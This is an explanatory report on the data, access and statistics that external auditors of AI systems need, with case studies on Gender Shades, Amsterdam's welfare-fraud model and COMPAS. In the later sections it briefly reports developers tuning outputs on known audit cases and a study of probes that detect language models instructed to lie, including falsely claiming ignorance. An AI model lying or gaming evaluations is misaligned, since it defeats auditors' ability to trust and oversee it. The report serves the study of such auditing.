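# Data sets for external audits of AI systems: what auditors need, how they get it, and what they can do without training data

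## What external auditors do and what data they use

An external audit of an AI system is an assessment of the system by a person or body outside the organisation that built or uses it. Regulators, university researchers, journalists, campaign groups and specialist firms all carry out such audits. Some of the systems they examine make or guide decisions about individuals, such as which job applicants get an interview or which benefit claims go to a fraud investigator. Others are general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The auditor usually wants to know how well the system works and whether it treats groups of people differently. Answering either question requires counting cases, and the developer or user of the system (the audited organisation, for short) usually holds the data on those cases.

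*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against existing standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. Measuring the system against something distinguishes an audit from a general review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. For example, an auditor might verify a vendor's claim that its tool is 90% accurate, or evaluate from scratch whether the tool is less accurate for women than for men. The evaluation will probably need more data, because the vendor may never have produced separate figures for women and men.

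### Who counts as external

Companies see far more of their own systems than any outsider does, but their test results can be hard to trust. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest: the company that decides whether its system is safe enough to release also wants to release it on time. Outsiders may also think to measure something that the regular testers left out. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested commercial products regularly for years without measuring demographic differences. After an outside audit called Gender Shades, the institute measured them and found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The institute was already independent of the vendors, but independence alone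 had not led it to break its results down by group.

Auditors conventionally sort audits by who performs them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner examines the product or hires someone to do it, as when a public body checks software it is buying. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose examines the product. This scheme leaves out journalists and academics who investigate a system uninvited. Raji and colleagues note that such work is not conventionally considered an audit, although it has produced some of the best-known findings of bias. More recent writers mostly call it auditing. The broader usage makes sense when the subject is data, since uninvited investigators need the same records as invited ones and have a much harder time getting them.

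Some people would call a consultant hired by the audited company a third party, but others would say the work isn't external oversight because the company pays for it. Raji and colleagues define external oversight strictly, as oversight by parties with no direct employment or contractual tie to the audited organisation. They cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of the hiring-software company HireVue as a warning about what can happen when the company controls publication. New York City's rule on automated hiring tools, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), is more permissive. It disqualifies anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who during the audit has an employment relationship with, or a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. A commissioned audit can still count as independent, since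 in the rule's own example an employer asks the vendor for an audit and the vendor gives the auditor the data.

In a commissioned audit, who chose the records affects the figures at least as much as who paid. An honest auditor given hand-picked records will report accurate figures for an unrepresentative group of people. Brundage and colleagues discuss a version of this problem at the companies that build the most capable models. Their "completeness problem" is the task of confirming that a company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and governance process. They propose four levels of assurance for audits, but consider the top two, at which auditors would take much less on trust, not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

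### Training, validation, test and audit data

Most systems that auditors examine learned their behaviour from examples. A lender that wants to predict which applicants will repay, for instance, collects records of past loans. Each record includes the applicant's details and whether the borrower repaid. The lender then divides the records into sets for different purposes.

The largest portion is usually the training data. A learning procedure uses these loans to adjust the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the model's predictions match the recorded repayments as closely as possible. The developer still has to decide other things, such as how complicated the model should be and when to stop training. A model that is too complicated can learn the quirks of particular borrowers and do badly on new ones, a problem called overfitting. So the developer compares different versions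 on validation data. Finally, the developer runs the chosen version on test data, loans that were not used in training or tuning, to estimate how well it will do on new borrowers.

European law uses the same division. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines training data as data for fitting a system's "learnable parameters", and validation data as data for evaluating the trained system and tuning its other settings. Testing data are for an "independent evaluation" that confirms the expected performance before the system goes on the market. The evaluation can be "independent" without an outsider doing it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that developers mostly evaluated their proprietary systems in-house and disclosed the methods and results selectively.

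Audit data are the cases on which the auditor measures the system, whoever supplied them. The developer's training data are a poor choice for this because the model was trained on the answers, and a good score may show only that it memorized them. The developer's test data are better, but the developer chose them, they date from before launch, and they may describe different people from those the system is now used on. For example, a lender that trained and tested a model on its existing branch customers and then opened an online service may have a sound test result for the branch customers but not know how the model treats online applicants.

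Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that tests before deployment give only a narrow view of a system, because the mix of cases changes over time, users adapt their behaviour to the system's outputs, and people use it in ways nobody planned. They propose continuing to audit after launch, with data from actual use.

A full set of audit data for a decision system has four parts. The inputs are the details the system received about each person, and the outputs are what it predicted or decided. The outcome record is the fact against which the auditor judges an output, such as whether a borrower repaid. The protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Auditors rarely get all four together. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes some of the ways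 they have assembled the data. For its 2016 audit of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, the news organisation ProPublica obtained individual records with the tool's outputs through a public records request. Researchers who audited a risk tool used by the US immigration enforcement agency got labelled records through court orders. Researchers who audited PredPol, which predicts where crime will occur, had no ready-made set of labelled outputs, so they ran the model themselves, using de-identified police records and an artificial population.

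"Test data" means something different under the New York rule than it does to developers. Under the rule, "historical data" are data that employers or employment agencies collected while using the tool on real candidates, and "test data" are any other data used in the bias audit. An audit summary that mentions "test data" without saying which meaning it uses may mislead readers.

### Kinds of access

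Most of the current terms for what an auditor can see come from Casper and colleagues, who took three from software testing and added two of their own.

- **Black-box access** lets the auditor design inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs. This is query access.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the inner workings, for instance the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words.
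- **White-box access** opens the whole system, including its parameters and the calculations that happen inside it, and lets the auditor train it further to see what changes. In a variant that the paper names "de facto white-box", the auditor can run any such analysis indirectly but cannot copy the parameters.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers the context: documents, source code, training data, details of how the organisation uses the system, and results of internal tests.

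Definitions of white-box access differ on whether it includes training data. Casper's scheme places training data outside the box, so an auditor can have every parameter of a model and still know nothing about the data it learned from. The glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing*, however, lists training data under white-box access. An audit report that claims "white-box access" should therefore state whether the auditor saw the training data.

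Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they miss rare failures, and their results depend on which inputs they thought of. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the test in advance can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. Google took the opposite position in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

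Google had a point, though, about questions that concern only a system's outputs. For example, an auditor who has a hiring tool's outputs learns nothing more from its parameters about the share of women it shortlists. The case for deeper access is strongest when auditors are looking for rare failures or trying to explain why a system behaves as it does.

Query access has a different weakness in audits of group differences. It supplies only outputs, so the auditor must bring realistic inputs and, to measure error rates, outcome records and group membership. Conversely, a spreadsheet of last year's decisions may contain all of those, but the auditor can't use it to test a new case. Zaccour and colleagues classify access by the data the auditor receives. In their Scenario A, the auditor receives only aggregate counts for each group. In Scenario B, the auditor receives individual records and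 either the system's outputs or the means to obtain them. In Scenario C, the auditor has individual records but no outputs, knows the type and settings of the organisation's model, and has to train a copy.

The access auditors get depends mostly on who they are. Vadlamani and colleagues list white-box access as typical for internal teams and grey-box access as typical for trusted third-party auditors. Regulators get either white-box or grey-box access. External researchers, civil society and ordinary users typically have only black-box access.

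### Measures of group difference

Auditors commonly start with a confusion matrix, a table that counts correct and incorrect outputs of each kind. A "positive" output places a person in the category the system is built to identify, such as shortlisted candidates or suspected fraud cases, whether or not the person welcomes it. True positives (TP) are people correctly placed in the category, and false positives (FP) are people incorrectly placed in it. True negatives (TN) are people correctly left out, and false negatives (FN) are people incorrectly left out.

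Suppose that a hiring tool screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and that 200 in each group are in fact qualified.

| | Group A: shortlisted | Group A: rejected | Group B: shortlisted | Group B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 150 (TP) | 50 (FN) | 120 (TP) | 80 (FN) |
| Unqualified | 150 (FP) | 650 (TN) | 80 (FP) | 720 (TN) |

Three rates follow for each group.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
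|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone in the group | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |
| True positive rate | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 150 ÷ 200 = 75% | 120 ÷ 200 = 60% |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 150 ÷ 800 = 18.75% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable output, which in this example is the positive one. To compare groups, an auditor can divide or subtract:

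- Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group = 20% ÷ 30% = 0.67 for group B.
- Difference in selection rates = 20% − 30% = −10 percentage points. Researchers call this the statistical parity difference, and zero means parity.

The New York City rule uses the impact ratio. For tools that give a score instead of a yes or no, it replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the whole sample's median. The rule took effect on July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's notice of adoption, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023).

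A ratio of 0.67 is below 0.8, the level under which American employment practice has long treated a ratio as a warning sign. This benchmark, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from federal guidelines on employee selection and may lose its official basis. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the guidelines. The National Law Review noted that final action was projected for November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027, and no final rule was out at the time of writing.

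True positive rates show whether the tool overlooks good candidates, which selection rates alone cannot. A qualified applicant has a 75% chance of being shortlisted in group A but only 60% in group B. For unqualified applicants, the chances are 18.75% in group A and 10% in group B. The tool therefore favors group A among both qualified and unqualified applicants. Some auditors combine the two gaps into the average odds difference, which here is the mean of −15 and −8.75 points, or about −11.9.

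Other measures from the same table make the tool look better for group B. Its overall accuracy, the share of applicants it sorts correctly, is 80% in group A and 84% in group B. Of the people it shortlists, 50% are qualified in group A and 60% in group B. A vendor could truthfully report that the tool is more accurate for group B and that its recommendations of group B candidates are more reliable, even though qualified people in group B are at a disadvantage.

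The dispute over COMPAS was somewhat similar. ProPublica reported that the tool's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. Its developer replied that the tool met another standard, calibration, under which a given score should correspond to the same rate of reoffending in every group. Vadlamani and colleagues infer from the dispute that analysts using the same data can reach conflicting conclusions unless someone specifies the criterion first. Zaccour and colleagues treat such measures as a diagnostic starting point, which seems right, because an auditor can use a gap to decide where to investigate. Whether the gap amounts to unlawful discrimination depends on the context and the law, and with far fewer applicants than in the example, it might be due to chance.

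### From the audit question to the data

Each measure requires particular columns of data, so an auditor can start from the audit question and work out the minimum data the audited organisation must supply.

| Audit question | Minimum data | Form that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system favour one group in its selections? | Outputs and group membership | Counts for each group |
| Does it make more mistakes about one group? | Outputs, group membership and outcome records | A confusion matrix for each group |
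| Does the output change when one detail about a person changes? | Inputs that the auditor writes, and the resulting outputs | Query access |
| Does a gap remain between people with similar records? | Inputs, outputs and group membership, plus outcome records if the gap is in error rates | One row for each person |
| What caused the gap? | Inputs and outputs, and often training data, documents or access to internals | Individual records and some access beyond queries |

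The upper rows require little data. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the algorithm that the Dutch tax administration used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. According to Zaccour and colleagues, its analysis of the algorithm's past decisions used only confusion matrices. The institute had none of the inputs and could not query the model, but its figures still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. An organisation can supply such counts for each group without releasing anyone's file, but only if it has recorded who belongs to which group, and many have not.

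However, an auditor who receives only totals cannot check how the organisation arrived at them or investigate a new question, such as whether the gap is wider among older women. The auditor needs individual records for that.

Finding the cause of a disparity is harder still. Suppose the auditor of the hiring tool wants to know why qualified people in group B fare worse. With the inputs, the auditor can compare qualified applicants from both groups who have the same experience and education, and may find that most of the gap is among people who took a career break. With query access as well, the auditor can submit the same application with and without the break and compare the outputs. If the break leads to a worse result, the auditor knows that the tool penalises breaks, but not how it came to do so. The past hires in the training data may have included hardly anyone who had taken a break,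 or the managers who labelled those examples may have marked such people down. Casper and colleagues argue that data and records of method let auditors trace a problem to its source, and that knowing a system learned from an unrepresentative group of people can suggest which biases to test for.

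## Representative audit data and sample size

People often call a data set representative without saying whom it represents. In *Representation in AI Evaluations*, Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) suggest asking which attribute the data represent and which people. The EU's AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" data for high-risk systems, judged against the people on whom the system is intended to be used. That is a reasonable choice, but it does not suit every audit question.

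Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year, 3% of them from a minority group. To measure how well the lender's system works overall, an auditor should randomly sample current applications. This sample represents the system's current applicants, so it gives sound estimates of overall accuracy and of how many people the system wrongly turns down. However, the overall figures mostly reflect the majority. If the system gets 5% of majority applications and 25% of minority applications wrong, its overall error rate is 5.6%, which looks unremarkable.

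The lender's own records represent only the past applicants whose files it kept. They are suited to answering questions and checking claims about the lender's decisions on those applicants, such as whether it approved men and women at the same rate last year. How much an auditor can infer from them about next year's applicants depends on how much the applicants and the system have changed.

To compare groups, an auditor does best with roughly equal numbers from each, even when the groups differ greatly in size in the real population. The cases within each group still have to be typical of that group. Bergman and colleagues give the example of a system that detects hate speech in Portuguese. A random sample of online Portuguese text would be mostly Brazilian. An auditor could correct for this by collecting the same amount from Mozambique, but if Mozambican text is hard to find, the sample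 might still lack much of the abusive vocabulary people use there. Bergman and colleagues therefore recommend covering the range of cases in each group, even if one group then needs many more examples than another.

They also warn against taking a system's users as the reference population. When police use face recognition, for example, the people in the photographs bear the consequences of its mistakes. Few test-set builders seem to think about groups. Of 32 papers that Bergman and colleagues reviewed from the 2022 data sets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, only three explicitly considered groups when constructing the data.

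### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known demonstration that a test set's make-up can hide errors. It audited software that labels a photograph of a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++).

Gender Shades began with two existing sets of test photographs. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government set whose creators had aimed for geographic diversity, and 86.2% of Adience, a set for testing gender and age classification. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women. A classifier that mislabelled a third of those women and nobody else would still have an accuracy above 98%.

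Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, whose parliaments had a high share of women and whose populations differ widely in skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to classify skin. The researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, or about 270 people. The products mislabelled at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

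The parliamentarians do not represent the people whose photographs such software usually handles. Official portraits have steady lighting and a fixed pose, so the products might do worse on ordinary snapshots. The audit is still strong evidence that the products failed darker-skinned women, but it is much weaker evidence that skin colour was the reason. By the paper's counts, about 97% of the darker faces came from the African parliaments and 87% of the lighter faces from the European ones. Skin type was therefore correlated with facial features and with any differences in how the parliaments took their portraits. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a later analysis by Muthukumar, which concluded that skin type itself had a minimal effect on classification.

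*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the products on the same portraits in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, did much worse, mislabelling 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women. *Saving Face* (2020) reported a similar pattern on a set of celebrity photographs. Clarifai, the only company in that test whose gender classifier had never been publicly audited, had notably larger gaps than its competitors.

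Companies seem to have fixed what auditors measured and publicised. But the 2018 retest can't show how much of the improvement carried over to other faces, because by then the companies knew which portraits the auditors would use. Some evaluators of face recognition keep their test images secret for this reason.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Auditors of decision systems can rarely build a test set from scratch. They mostly work with cases from the organisation's own procedures, and these can differ a good deal from those the system is later used on. Amsterdam discovered this when it tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications.

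The model, called Smart Check, gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, none of them explicitly a protected attribute, and marked high-scoring applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed it with the city's cooperation. The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center. Those cases represented the people the city had chosen to investigate, and more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

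The city judged fairness by the false positive share rather than the false positive rate. The share is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. For its first realistic test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens.

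The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. It did the reverse among cases that had not merited investigation. Most of the nationality gap disappeared after retraining, but the direction of the bias changed again when the city piloted the model on live applications.

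| Who or what flagged the applications | Groups with more wrongful flags |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women; Dutch nationals |
| Original model, before the pilot | Men (by 14%); people without Dutch citizenship (by 30%); people with a non-Western nationality (almost double) |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Western and non-Western nationalities about equal |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women (by 22%); Dutch nationals |

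Lighthouse dates the pilot to June to August 2023, but the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives April to July. In that entry, the city says the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city based this on the earlier tests and had no equivalent evidence about live applications. During the pilot, the model flagged more people than the city wanted and was no better than caseworkers at finding problem applications. The city stopped the project in November 2023.

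Lighthouse Reports has a likely explanation for the excess of flags, but not for the change in the direction of the bias. So many of the training cases had merited investigation that the score needed for a flag was probably too low for ordinary applicants. The bias might have changed direction because the mix of applicants changed, or by chance, since the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications.

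The tests also missed full-time parents. Lighthouse found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag them, and that reweighting by nationality had widened this gap. The city later said that it had not included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis. All these figures come from counts that the city produced by running Lighthouse's tests on its own records. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

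### How many cases an auditor needs

An auditor can estimate how far chance might have distorted a gap. For selection rates p₁ and p₂ in random samples of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. If the auditor drew many such samples, the gap measured in about 95% of them would be within this margin of the true gap.

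Suppose the lender's system approves 30% of majority applicants and 24% of minority applicants. A random sample of 10,000 applicants will contain about 9,700 from the majority and 300 from the minority.

- The majority term is 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 9,700 = 0.000022.
- The minority term is 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300 = 0.000608.
- The sum is 0.000630, and its square root is 0.0251.
- The margin is 1.96 × 0.0251 = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

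The auditor would report a gap of 6 points, give or take 4.9. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 300 minority applicants. Even with unlimited majority applicants, the margin of error would fall only to 4.8 points, so the size of the smallest group matters far more than the size of the whole sample.

| Sample | Majority cases | Minority cases | Margin for the gap | Margin for the overall approval rate |
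|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 9,700 | 300 | 4.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 at random | 970 | 30 | 15.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 500 from each group | 500 | 500 | 5.5 points | 3.9 points |

With 1,000 random cases, the plausible range for the gap between the groups runs from about 10 points in the minority's favour to 22 points against it, so the auditor learns almost nothing about how the groups compare. Sampling 500 people from each group instead estimates the gap nearly as well as 10,000 random cases would. However, it estimates the overall approval rate less well than 1,000 random cases, because it includes far fewer people from the majority, who make up 97% of applicants.

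Small groups also make the impact ratio unstable. In this example, the true ratio is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8, exactly the four-fifths benchmark. With only 30 minority applicants, 7 approvals would give a ratio of 0.78 and 8 would give 0.89, so a single decision could determine whether the lender appears to meet the benchmark.

A sample just large enough to make the margin of error smaller than the expected gap will often fail to detect that gap. With 500 people from each group and a true gap of 6 points, the auditor has only about a 57% chance of getting a result that rules out a gap of zero. For an 80% chance, the auditor needs about 860 people per group. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many cases.

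Comparing error rates takes even more data, because each rate is calculated from only part of the sample. For the hiring tool described earlier, with 1,000 applicants in each group, the 10-point gap in selection rates has a margin of error of 3.8 points. The true positive rates are calculated from only the 200 qualified applicants in each group, so their 15-point gap has a margin of error of 9.1 points.

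The same formula gives a rough idea of how strong the evidence from the Amsterdam pilot is. Suppose that its 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A share 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, a gap of 3.3 points with a margin of 3.6, so chance alone could have produced it. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points with a margin of 4.1, and chance would be a slightly less likely explanation. These rates are illustrative, but Lighthouse has published the real counts, so anyone can redo the calculation. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, told the reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. With so few applications, the city probably could not have said so even if the model had been fair.

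The margin of error reflects only chance variation in which records are sampled. With a million records of branch customers, the margin would be tiny, but the auditor would still know nothing about online applicants.

### Sampling by group and reweighting

Stratified sampling means drawing a set number of cases at random from each group. Someone must know each person's group before drawing the sample, so many organisations cannot use it. Where it is possible, it is usually the easiest way for an auditor to improve a comparison between groups.

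The auditor must then correct for the imbalance when estimating anything about the whole population. In the sample of 500 from each group, the raw approval rate is 27%, halfway between 30% and 24%. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.97 × 30% + 0.03 × 24% = 29.8%, the right figure for all the lender's applicants.

Auditors can also use weights to correct a sample they did not design. If online customers make up 40% of current applicants but only 10% of the available records, the auditor can give each online record a weight of four and each branch record a weight of two-thirds. This changes only the audit's measurements, whereas Amsterdam's reweighting changed what the model learned.

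Weights cannot add information, however. Bergman and colleagues compare heavy weighting to making copies of the same few people. If 30 minority applicants are weighted to count as 500, the margin of error should still reflect a sample of 30. Weights also cannot correct for people who are missing from the data altogether, or for a difference that nobody recorded.

### Intersecting groups

A system can select men and women at the same rate, and older and younger people at the same rate, and still disadvantage older women. Suppose a tool shortlists 30% of older men and 30% of younger women, but only 10% of older women and 10% of younger men, and the four groups are the same size. The selection rate is then 20% for men, women, older people and younger people, so an auditor who checks sex and age separately will find no gap.

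Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, objected that reweighting by nationality might reduce bias against migrants overall while leaving the model unfair to migrant women. If the city fixed that, the model might still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes, and such biases would be hard to detect.

Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. In the lender's random sample of 10,000, the 300 minority applicants might include 150 women, of whom perhaps 30 are over 50. At an approval rate of 24%, the margin of error for those 30 women is about 15 percentage points. Checking many combinations also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 40 groups at the usual 95% level should expect about two apparent gaps even if the system is fair. The simplest correction is to require stronger evidence for each group,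 but this widens every margin by about 65%, so the auditor needs nearly three times as many cases for the same precision.

*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) offers techniques for estimating such gaps more robustly. Better statistics can help where groups are small, but they can't replace people who are absent from the data. Bergman and colleagues say that nobody can "solve" the question of how finely to divide groups, and that the cost of good labels for each combination often limits an audit. A sensible auditor will probably choose a few combinations in advance and collect enough cases for each, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

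### Stopping when the evidence suffices

These calculations assume that the auditor fixes the sample size beforehand. Checking results as they come in and stopping once a gap appears can save money on queries, but with ordinary statistics it produces too many false positives. An auditor who calculates a 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first interval that excludes zero, will report a gap in about 19% of perfectly fair systems instead of 5%.

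Sequential tests use stopping rules designed for checking the results repeatedly as they come in. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026), the auditor first sets a tolerance, such as a gap of 5 percentage points between two groups' selection rates. After each output, the auditor finds the pair of rates that best fits the results so far with a gap above the tolerance, and the best-fitting pair with a gap within it. If the pair above the tolerance makes the results at least 16 times as likely as the other pair does, the auditor stops and reports a violation. If the pair within the tolerance makes them at least 4.75 times as likely, the auditor stops and reports compliance. Otherwise the auditor queries another case. If the audit reaches its query limit without a decision, it is inconclusive.

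Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried this on small neural networks that use census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Sex was the protected attribute, and the limit was 4,000 queries. They ran each audit 20 times.

| Data set and measure | True gap | Average queries | Correct decisions | Correct with a fixed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 100% (4,000 queries) |
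| California census survey, selection rate | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 100% (4,000 queries) |
| Adult, true positive rate | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 100% (3,362 queries) |

The method greatly reduces the number of samples needed when a system is far over the limit, but only slightly when it is close. Most of the failures were inconclusive results, and wrong decisions were rare. An auditor who uses this method should therefore report "inconclusive" as a separate result, since a company might otherwise present it as a pass. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also note that they took their stopping thresholds from a simpler test, so the thresholds do not guarantee exact error rates.

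Letting the auditor see the model's raw internal scores, instead of only its decisions, cut the average number of queries for the California data from 2,349 to 708. With the scores, the auditor tested for a gap in average scores, which is not quite the same as a gap in decisions. Seeing the scores did not consistently help with true positive rates.

### Data, computing power and model access

If access can sometimes replace queries, regulators and companies could in principle trade one for the other. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) set out to measure how much of one resource makes up for less of another, with computing power as a third resource. They simulate the auditor with a neural network, called a probe, that receives information about a model and estimates whatever the audit is meant to find out. They train the probe repeatedly with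 different amounts of access, data and computing power, and record how well it does each time. They can then draw curves through the combinations that perform equally well. If a curve runs from much access and few queries to little access and many queries, the auditor can swap one resource for the other.

For their fairness task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, adjusting the training so that the gap in average predictions between two groups was large for some classifiers and small for others. The probe had to estimate this gap for classifiers it had not seen. It received between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group. Access ranged from the predictions alone, through the raw score behind each prediction, to all the hidden layers, which hold the intermediate calculations. The researchers measured computing power by the size of the probe, from 500 to 200,000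 parameters.

Data and computing power mattered more than access. A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points if the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. Goyal and colleagues explain that the outputs already contain the information needed to compare two averages.

The result for data should hold widely, since it follows from the same arithmetic as the standard error. The result for computing power is more specific to the experiment. The probe had to learn to estimate a gap, whereas an auditor can do so in a spreadsheet by counting approvals in each group. The probe also learned from 1,155 similar classifiers whose true gaps the researchers knew, and no ordinary auditor will have such a collection. Goyal and colleagues intend the framework for researchers in controlled conditions, who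 can use it to inform rules about what auditors should get.

Access mattered most in two other tasks, detecting whether a developer had manipulated its responses to the auditor and detecting lies by four large language models. Each lie-detection probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

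The training data for these probes came from models instructed to lie about simple factual statements. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds of lies, such as a model claiming not to know the answer to a harmful question. Adding more transcripts of the original kind often lowered scores on these other lies slightly, perhaps because the probe became too specialised.

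In their fairness experiment, Goyal and colleagues avoided that problem by drawing the probe's queries from the same distribution they used to define the true gap. Their figures show how much additional queries help when the audit data are representative. Amsterdam, by contrast, could have run many more tests on its old applications and still not learned how the model would treat the people who applied in 2023.

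## Outcome records and the meaning of a correct decision

To calculate error rates, an auditor needs outcome records, which show whether each output was right. These records have some common faults. They may measure a substitute for the outcome in question, such as arrests instead of crimes, or exist only for the people the system selected. They may also take years to complete, and the decision itself may change the outcome.

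### Arrest as a record of crime

ProPublica had to assemble the outcome records itself for its audit of COMPAS, the reoffending tool described earlier, and *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes the method. The sheriff of Broward County, Florida, released the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and the reporters kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They did not count traffic tickets or missed court dates.

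| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number with two-year results | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Low score among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

The reporters checked 400 random cases and found matching errors in 3.75% of them, too few to explain a gap of more than 20 points in false positive rates.

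*Response to ProPublica*, which the developer Northpointe published under its later name, Equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Northpointe relied on the last row of the table, which shows that a medium or high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. This standard is called predictive parity. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the tool on the closely related ground of calibration in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

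The two sides were using compatible figures. If p is the share of a group with a new arrest, and PPV is the share of medium and high scores that prove right, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

If a tool flagged 65% of the defendants in each group who were later arrested, and 60% of its warnings in each group were right, the arrest rates in the table would still give it a false positive rate of 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. An imperfect tool cannot equalise all three measures when the groups' arrest rates differ. A judge who wants to know what a high score means will care most about predictive parity. For defendants who would not have reoffended, the false positive rate seems more relevant, because it gives their chance of a damaging score.

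Both sides also measured the tool against arrests. ProPublica had good reason to, since Northpointe had used arrests in its own validation study. But if police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, some predictions about Black defendants will look correct only because of that disparity, and auditors can't detect this from arrest records. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), which retests the COMPAS scores, notes that valid proxies for offending are notoriously hard to obtain.

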